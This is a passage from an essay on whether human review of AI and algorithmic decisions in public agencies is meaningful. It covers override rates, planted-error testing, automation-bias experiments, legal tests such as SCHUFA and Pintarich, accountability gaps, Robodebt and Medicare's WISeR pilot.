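Even an excellent reviewer can correct only the files they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about AI in public services, based on a small experiment with one model and one task. The experiment did not test how well reviewers perform. If the disability office sent officers only the claims on which the system reported low confidence, a wrong refusal with high reported confidence would reach the claimant without human review.

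Agencies can also put people further from the individual decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from one *on* the loop, who watches and steps in when something looks unusual, and one *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results. The last arrangement can handle huge numbers of cases, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late. They can also see patterns that someone reading single files would miss, such as the system refusing people with chronic pain twice as often as others. A disability office needs to review both individual files and overall results, and signing each file does not accomplish either.

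### Why a low override rate proves little

Critics often cite the share of recommendations that officials overrule, and a share close to zero looks damning. Caputo would have auditors monitor both this share and the pace of approvals. If an official never overrules the system, or seems to do so at random, Caputo would take that as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight.

Pace is a good test, since nobody reads ten pages in 135 seconds. The override rate is much harder to interpret, because even a careful officer will rarely overrule an accurate system. Suppose the system makes one mistake in every 1,000 files. An officer who reads 15 files a day gets through 300 in a working month, and there is a 74% chance that none of them contains a mistake, so he could do his job perfectly all month and never disagree. If the system is wrong in 2% of files, the chance of a month without a mistake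 is about 0.2%, and an officer who never disagrees is almost certainly missing mistakes. The override rate is therefore informative only if you already know how often the system is wrong, which is usually in dispute.

An agency could find out more by planting errors. It would take old files on which a panel of experienced officers agreed, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the normal queue. A supervisor would stop any resulting letters from going out. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

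The table shows what the agency might find over 1,000 ordinary files and 50 planted errors. It assumes a careful officer catches nine in ten mistakes and never overrules a correct recommendation.

| Officer | Mistakes by the system in 1,000 ordinary files | Ordinary files overruled | Planted errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file | 20 | 18 | 45 |
| Overrules at random | 20 | 18 | 1 |
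| Signs everything | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads every file, with a better system | 1 | About 1 | 45 |

The first two officers have identical override rates, and the last two have nearly identical ones. The planted errors distinguish the careful officers from the others in both pairs.

The planted errors must resemble the system's real ones, such as a missed paragraph in a medical report, and must be rare, or officers will become more alert than usual. The test also works only for files on which experts agree, so it measures whether officers catch clear mistakes but provides little evidence about close calls. Officers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files it has altered. If nearly all officers fail, the most likely cause is the 135 seconds, and the agency should hire more people or stop describing the process as human review.

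### Experiments on how officials use advice

Automation bias is well documented in aviation and medicine, but experiments on public decisions have had more mixed results. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three such experiments, all from the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

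This is only partly reassuring. The comparison shows that people did not defer more to a machine than to a person, but they might still defer too much to both. A disability officer who signs whatever he receives is a nominal decision-maker whether the recommendation comes from software or a colleague.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call *selective adherence*. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. If officials behave the same way, human review could make a fair system's results unfair, because reviewers would correct its mistakes about some groups more readily than its mistakes about others.

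The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may simply be less prone to the bias than other people, and a single round of testing can't establish which explanation is right.

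Dutch police officers were selective in a different way. In *'Just like I thought'*, officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. So officers can resist bad advice, but they may also resist good advice that would have corrected a prejudice. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust, which casts doubt on the common proposal to make review meaningful by giving officials an explanation with each recommendation.

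*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with the general public in an experiment. Participants first made their own identification and then saw advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with high or low confidence. Both groups changed their answers most often after confident advice from the AI and least often after hesitant advice from the human, though the differences within the general public were not statistically significant. The cadets changed their answers much less overall, and they responded to how confident the advice was rather than to whether it came from a machine. Their training may explain this, but the experiment did not test the cause, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

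AI systems can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their old habits. Officials may therefore not keep following a system, even if it is accurate.

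None of these experiments had participants review 200 files a day for a year. Participants mostly had time to think and knew they were being studied, so real offices probably do worse than the results suggest. For officials who sign AI decisions without disclosing the AI's role, the most relevant finding may be that people correct fewer mistakes when correcting them takes effort.

### Ben Green's objection, and the case for human review

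In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they mostly can't, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. He writes that they "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). The official who signs then tends to get the blame.

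Wilson and colleagues named their paper after the practice of making a system sound safe by vaguely mentioning a "human in the loop", which they compare to greenwashing. They cite a survey of more than 100 studies which found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where the AI was no better than the human, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

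Some arithmetic shows why the first part of this is likely and the inference is doubtful. Suppose reviewers check all 100,000 disability claims, catch half of the system's mistakes, and wrongly overrule 1% of its correct recommendations.

| Mistakes by the system | Mistakes that reviewers correct | Mistakes that reviewers add | Mistakes left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 900 | 5,900 |
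| 2,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 |
| 500 | 250 | 995 | 1,245 |

With the worst system, review prevents a net 4,100 mistakes. With the middle one it makes little difference, and with the best one it causes more mistakes than it prevents. But the total number of mistakes after review still falls as the system improves. In this example, a better model makes the reviewers less useful without harming claimants. Outcomes would get worse only if reviewers also became more careless as they came to trust the system, which does happen but is a separate effect.

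The strongest defence of human review starts from the same numbers. An overworked officer might catch half the mistakes, but an agency can do better if it gives officers half an hour for each case, the full file and the freedom to disagree. It can also let them turn a refusal into an award on their own authority but require a second opinion before turning an award into a refusal. Most of the mistakes they add would then be wrongful payments, which cost money but don't leave a disabled person without an income.

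Human review also has benefits that accuracy figures don't measure. An officer can phone a claimant whose form makes no sense, notice that a whole town's claims are failing because its hospital changed the layout of its reports, or refuse to carry out an unlawful instruction. Green's evidence doesn't show that officials fail at these tasks, and the case of the social worker with the faulty summary shows that ordinary reading sometimes prevents serious harm.

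Green and the defenders of human review disagree less than they seem to. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to get democratic approval before they adopt it. He doesn't propose to remove people and leave the algorithms running. Defenders of human review should welcome his requirement, because it would distinguish offices like the half-hour one from offices like the 135-second one. An agency that can't pass a planted-error test should not be able to cite its officers as a safeguard.

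Individual review also can't repair a bad policy. An officer who reads every page may correctly apply a cut-off score that is far too strict. For policy choices such as where to set the cut-off, Santoro proposes "guardrails" that politicians and agencies set before a system goes into use, including limits on what it may optimise, thresholds that send a case to a person, and automatic pauses when results leave the expected range. These would complement real review well, but he is too ready to treat them as a solution to nominal review, since sending a case to a person achieves little if that person has only two minutes to review it.

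### How the law tests human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in principle prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that a law authorises, a contract requires or the person has explicitly agreed to. As with the German and French limits, an agency might hope to escape the prohibition by adding an official at the end of the process. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA.

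SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

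The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On a narrower reading of the law, OQ would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have counted as having decided anything.

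The court's reasoning fits the undeclared signature well, since the officer draws about as strongly on the recommendation as anyone could. But the court's case involved three separate parties, whereas the disability office both runs the system and employs the officer. It is also unclear how to tell whether someone draws strongly on a score. If courts look at how often decisions match the score, they will have the same problem as with override rates. A careful officer with an accurate system would agree with it in almost all cases and look just like one who signs without reading.

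Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This provision has been fully in force since February 5, 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their health. An officer's involvement would probably not count as meaningful if they only had time to read one page of ten, but it probably would if they had half an hour.

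A person subject to a solely automated decision has the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. If the decision uses health data, as decisions on disability claims do, it is unlawful without explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest. The agency therefore has good reasons to insist that its officers are meaningfully involved.

Ministers can also change the test by regulation, if both Houses of Parliament approve, by specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to set a minimum review time or to declare a quick signature sufficient. The data protection regulator published draft guidance on March 31, 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, but guidance can't override such regulations.

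The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" the result. The officer with 200 files a day has that opportunity with each file, so under this test his decisions would never count as entirely automated.

The same question came before the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), but there it was the citizen who wanted to hold the government to a computer-generated letter. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter said that the office would accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich showed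 it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. *‘It is a bad look’* recounts that in May 2016 the tax office told him the letter had been a mistake and demanded some A$361,000 within 14 days.

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision, despite what the letter appeared to say. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. Pintarich's attempt to take the case to Australia's High Court failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

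Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision involves human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the official acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown its letters by saying that nobody had intended them as decisions.

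Kerr's approach is better for people who receive such letters. The majority's test is a poor safeguard against nominal decisions because only the agency knows what its officials were thinking. If an AI-drafted letter awards a benefit, the agency could later deny that anyone had decided to pay it. A claimant who is refused could in theory argue that nobody had decided her claim either, but she would first have to find out how the letter was produced. The test is also easy to pass, since an officer who merely glances at a recommendation and agrees with it has gone through a mental process.

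American law has the clearest statement of an official's duty to consider the evidence before deciding, but also one of the biggest obstacles to enforcing it. In the early 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for firms that traded livestock in Kansas City. He stated in his order that he had given "careful consideration" to "the entire record". The firms alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and knew the case only from talking to his staff. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". He held that the Secretary's statement was not conclusive, because officials could otherwise satisfy the law "by mere assertion".

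The Secretary could have assistants take, sift and analyse evidence, as long as he himself considered and appraised the evidence that justified his findings. On the same principle, an AI summary of a long record might be acceptable. A recommendation that the official relied on instead of the evidence would not be, even if the official told the claimant "I have considered your claim". However, the ruling rested on a statute that required a "full hearing", which many routine benefit decisions do not require at the first stage.

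The dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1941, after the firms' lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Courts may not question judges about their reasoning, and Frankfurter thought administrators deserved the same respect. In 1971 the Court allowed an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour, but a claimant can seldom produce that evidence without first getting answers from officials.

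Under the Morgan cases, an official must consider the evidence, but the person affected usually can't question him about whether he did. Frankfurter's concern was reasonable, since agencies would struggle to function if every disappointed party could cross-examine a minister. Computer records might offer a way around the problem. If a log shows that an officer opened and closed 200 files in a day, most of them for about two minutes, he can't have read them, even though the log doesn't reveal his reasoning. Courts could order agencies to disclose such logs without giving up the 1941 rule against questioning officials, although the Morgan cases don't settle whether they would.

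Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, addresses automation bias directly. It requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness is easy to provide but probably not very effective by itself, since an officer who knows about automation bias may still have only 135 seconds to decide.

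### Homeland Security's claim that people decide

Keeping a human involved in decisions can help an agency avoid safeguards on AI, as the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows. Federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for people to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. White House policy presumes that certain uses are high-impact. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that DHS concluded several of its tools in those categories were not high-impact because it did not rely fully on their output. Emily Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes many of the Trump administration's policies.

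Froude's main example is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. The tower scans the border, assesses whether a moving object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS argues in its public inventory that the tower isn't high-impact because it only alerts agents to what it has detected. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. In her view, the alerts are therefore a principal basis for sending officers there.

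She also argues more broadly that people can't review an AI system's output without being influenced by it. That is true, but by that standard almost every tool would be high-impact, including a search engine. As worded, the policy's test is how much the output matters, not whether it matters at all. One way to judge this is by what other evidence the official has. An agent who reaches the spot can see whether the alert was about a person or a cow, so he can correct a false alarm before anyone suffers a legal consequence. That puts him in a far better position than the disability officer. But nobody reviews the decision to send him, and an encounter with armed agents can be serious even if it ends without an arrest.

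DHS's reasoning is weaker for tools whose output an agent can't check on the spot. Froude also discusses ELITE, an app that immigration agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. An agent can't tell by looking at a house whether the app had good grounds for listing the person inside. Without access to the underlying records and time to read them, his review adds little.

"A principal basis" also doesn't mean the only basis. If DHS excluded tools because it does not rely on them *fully*, as Froude reports, it applied a much looser test than the one in the policy. DHS could support its position by publishing how long agents spend checking each output, what other evidence they see and how many planted errors they catch. Without this information, the statement that a human reviews the output doesn't show whether the review works.

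Military targeting is the hardest case, and the basic facts are in dispute. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. The sources said these checks served mainly to confirm that the target was male, even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria. Data on review times and on how often reviewers catch planted errors would help settle which account is right, but armies rarely publish either.

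## Who answers for a delegated decision

Suppose the disability office wrongly refuses a claim because its AI system misread a hospital letter. An officer signed the refusal, and his manager set the pace of 200 files a day. The agency bought the system, a company built it, and a minister answers to parliament for the office. With so many people involved, quite possibly none of them will answer for the mistake.

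### Bovens's three stages

Most scholars of government start from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or the press. The actor has a duty to tell the forum what it did and why. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, dismissal or an order to pay compensation.

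Hidden AI use can break each of these stages. The refusal letter attributes its reasons to the officer, so no forum learns that a system produced them. The officer can't explain reasoning he didn't do, and a tribunal has no reason to call the agency's engineers, who might know what went wrong. The officer will probably face any consequences, while the system keeps misreading hospital letters.

An appeal can still help the claimant, because a tribunal can read the hospital letter and award the benefit without knowing about the AI. But the tribunal will treat the error as one officer's mistake. If the same error affects 3,000 other people and most of them never appeal, those who don't will get nothing. This is an *accountability gap*, where a decision causes harm and nobody can be made to explain it and bear the consequences.

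The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the wider difficulty the "problem of many hands". Everyone involved in the disability office's decisions has an excuse, and all the excuses may be true. The minister didn't know about the system. The officer had 135 seconds. The agency relied on the company's tests, and the company's contract stated that a human would make every decision.

Bovens discusses several ways to assign responsibility when many hands contribute to a decision. A forum can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, or hold the person at the top responsible for everything below. It can also blame every member equally, or judge each person by what they contributed. Blaming everyone equally is unfair to junior staff. A sensible combination would make the agency compensate claimants at once, without anyone having to identify a culprit, and then judge individuals by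 what they knew and controlled. Judging individuals this way is possible only if the agency kept records of who chose the system, who tested it and who set the pace.

### Whether blame moves with the decision

Fiorina suggested that legislators delegate to escape blame, but this works only if the blame shifts to whoever receives the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with students in Zurich in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). Each group of four had 20 points to divide, which were worth real money. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave 9 each to the first two players and 1 each to the other two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who couldn't refuse it. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

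In another version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. The table shows the average punishment after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| He delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
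| The first player chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| He delegated to the die, which chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the first player's punishment by 69%, and delegating to the die cut it by 36%. The students seem to have expected this, since 17% of first players delegated when nobody could punish and 56% did when punishment was possible. The punishers continued to spare the delegator over ten rounds, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

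In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For about half of them, the delegate was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The person affected could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units. The people affected were generous even after failures, so escaping punishment in this study means getting a larger reward.

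After a failure, choosers in the machine group got 8.53 units on average if they had relied on their own work and 12.96 if they had delegated to the machine, a statistically significant difference. In the human group the figures were 7.29 and 8.26, and the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that it is easier to avoid punishment by delegating to machines than to people.

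This conclusion is less certain than it looks because it rests on one comparison being significant and the other not. Feier and colleagues do not report a direct test of the machine's advantage against the human's. Their published p-values imply that a gap this large would appear about one time in five if there were no real difference. Participants also didn't exploit the supposed advantage. They delegated to the machine only slightly more often, 56% against 46%, a difference that could easily be chance.

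A much larger study, Hüholt and Szech's *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), does find that people prefer to delegate to AI. In two experiments, a total of 5,639 participants chose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven, or let a delegate choose. In the first experiment, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was another participant. In the second, the figures were 28% and 18%. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially when they delegated to AI.

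People who feel less responsible for a choice are presumably readier to give it away, so a weaker sense of responsibility may be a cause of delegating rather than an effect. The human delegate was also a stranger with no expertise, so the experiment can't show that a minister would prefer an AI system to a good civil servant. But Hüholt and Szech also found that participants who could delegate to AI rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical. They suggest that people talk themselves into trusting the system because they want to get rid of the decision. An agency short of staff has even more reason to do this.

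The results change when the decision-maker is a public official. In an American survey experiment, 2,765 people read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others he had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. People blamed the judge slightly more when he had followed the algorithm than when he had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. Blame did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice. In a follow-up with 1,423 people, the increase was not significant, but there was still no sign that following the algorithm protected the judge from blame.

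These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in how much of the decision was handed over. The Zurich delegator gave up the choice completely, to a player who could have been fair, whereas the judge took advice but kept the decision. In the follow-up, respondents who thought he should have relied more on his own judgement blamed him more. The punishers in Zurich had also lost real money, while the survey respondents were judging an invented case that didn't affect them. A reasonable reading is that people blame whoever has the power to decide, and expect a judge to use that power himself.

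On that reading, a minister who openly gives a task to an agency may escape much of the blame for it, but an officer who signs an AI system's decisions will still take most of the blame for them. None of these experiments tested hidden delegation, since everyone assigning blame knew who or what had been involved. If nobody knows about the AI system, it can't reduce the blame on the officer. The agency can also stay silent while things go well and reveal the system when it needs an excuse.

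Officials may still believe that an algorithm protects them from blame. In Kentucky, judges who set bail receive a risk assessment of each defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, so judges who would have been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, for example, would be lenient in about 60. She attributes this to judges being able to point to the recommendation if someone they release then commits a crime.

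The survey suggests this excuse wouldn't impress the public much. But judges may not know that, or they may worry more about a local newspaper or an election opponent than about the average voter. Albright's data also can't fully rule out that judges found the recommendations persuasive. Either way, a recommendation can change what officials do even if it gives them no real protection.

### The moral crumple zone

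In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, and that this protects the system and the people who built it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the passengers don't absorb the force.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2020 they charged the backup driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to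 endangerment and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly to blame, because accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But her share of the punishment was much larger than her share of the blame. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, and people watching a machine that nearly always works are bound to lose attention.

The disability officer is in a similar position but is less to blame. He can't change the system, the cut-off or the pace of work, yet his name is on the letter. He has 135 seconds for each file, so if he doesn't read one, most of the blame belongs to whoever decided that was enough time. An officer who had half an hour and still didn't read the file would deserve blame himself.

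### Robodebt

In Australia, the people harmed by an automated system at first had to answer for its mistakes. From 2015 to 2019 the government ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights and treated any discrepancy as a sign of debt.

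An example with invented amounts shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. Under the rules, she can earn A$300 a fortnight before each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. She correctly reports earning nothing while on the benefit.

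| For each fortnight on benefit | True figures | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would claim A$4,550 from someone who owed nothing, and in many cases the department added a 10% penalty. That person could avoid this by finding payslips that might be several years old. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with a steady income, which people who move in and out of benefits usually don't have.

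Officials had used averaging before, but they had also investigated cases individually, about 20,000 a year. At its peak the scheme sent out 20,000 letters a week. The law required the government to establish what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average can't do. The government therefore had no legal authority for debts based on averaging alone.

The government had plenty of warning. In late 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients had no way to learn of them. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, but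 the department never had it finalised. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices testified before it. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejects the finding.

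The government refunded or cancelled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, in a settlement the Federal Court approved in 2021. After the royal commission exposed how much officials had known, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers, including the people who received the letters, bear these costs.

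Individual officials have faced much lighter consequences. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, two of them former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the commission could not punish those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. By the end of 2025 nobody had faced criminal charges over the scheme.

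Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and anyone with a payslip and a pencil could find the mistake. It is still a worrying precedent for AI, because stopping the scheme took more than two years after Carney explained the error in a few pages. A modern AI system might have detected that a person's income was uneven, but it would not have made an unlawful demand lawful or led officials to act on legal advice. If the AI system were hidden, a tribunal member would first have to discover that it existed and then find an error that might have no simple form. Australian agencies now have duties to disclose their use of AI, which would help only with the first of these tasks.

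### Medicare's AI reviewers

On January 1, 2026, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to review requests for medical treatment. CMS runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare seldom requires *prior authorisation*, meaning approval before a treatment. The pilot covers more than a dozen treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and some knee operations. According to the website Think Global Health, it affects about 6.4 million people.

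CMS announced the pilot publicly, so this is not a full case of undisclosed delegation. Doctors in the six states can ask one of six technology companies for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The regional contractors that normally process claims still issue the formal approval or denial, but a published rule requires them to follow the company's decision, so they are decision-makers in name only. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

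GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the notice that created the pilot to both houses of Congress before the pilot took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance, and that the department had informally told some members and committees about it. GAO had rejected this kind of argument before. Informally telling a few offices about a rule doesn't start the 60-day period in which Congress can use special procedures to block it.

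#### What the companies earn

CMS pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of what Medicare saves. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refused request on the average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's speed and accuracy. CMS pays nothing if the refusal is overturned when the doctor resubmits the request or the patient appeals.

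Suppose a treatment costs US$5,000 and the company's share is 20%, the figure a consultant suggested to Think Global Health. Ignoring the discount, the company earns US$1,000 if it refuses the treatment and nothing if it approves it. According to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, so a company with poor scores would still earn US$900 to US$950.

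CMS's rules partly discourage wrongful refusals. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but gets at most one payment per patient for each treatment, so it loses money on a wrongful refusal that the doctor fights. But the company still makes money if the doctor or patient gives up, which frail patients in pain are quite likely to do. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, which would be a much stronger deterrent than a 10% cut if companies expected CMS to impose these penalties.

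#### What the human reviewers do

Under CMS's rules, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, but software can approve a request on its own. This is sensible because a wrongful refusal usually harms a patient more than a wrongful approval. The head of Humata Health, which handles requests in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that the company approves 88% of requests immediately and that a doctor and a nurse review the rest.

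The reviewers seem to change outcomes. In its lawsuit against CMS, EFF claimed that the approval rate in Texas was 62% at first and 84% after human review. If so, reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the first stage had not approved (22 of every 38). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the remaining 16. Tests with planted errors could show that, though the clinicians would still be working for a company that earns money when they confirm a refusal.

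It is hard to find out who is responsible for the results. Humata and Cohere Health, the company for Texas, both referred questions about overall refusal rates to CMS, which didn't answer the website's questions. An engineer at one of the companies, who asked not to be named, said that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI differs little from older text-analysis software. This contradicts GAO's account, which is more reliable on how the pilot is supposed to work because it comes from the official documents. But the engineer may know something about what happens in practice.

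#### What came out only through a lawsuit

On January 29, 2026, EFF asked CMS for records on the companies' agreements, applications and payment terms (*FOIA Request*, 2026). CMS released nothing at first, and EFF sued on March 25 (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). Doctors and patients could already describe their own delays, and some called the trial "horrendous" in Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), but they couldn't see the pattern across companies.

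In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages that CMS had released because of the lawsuit. CMS had said companies should answer within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, so for a time the outcome of a request could depend on which state the patient lived in.

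A second release of over 800 pages followed on October 27 (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). It included warnings CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, questioned Virtix about "denial patterns", and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter, which had sent no decision letters, blamed technical problems and a late start.

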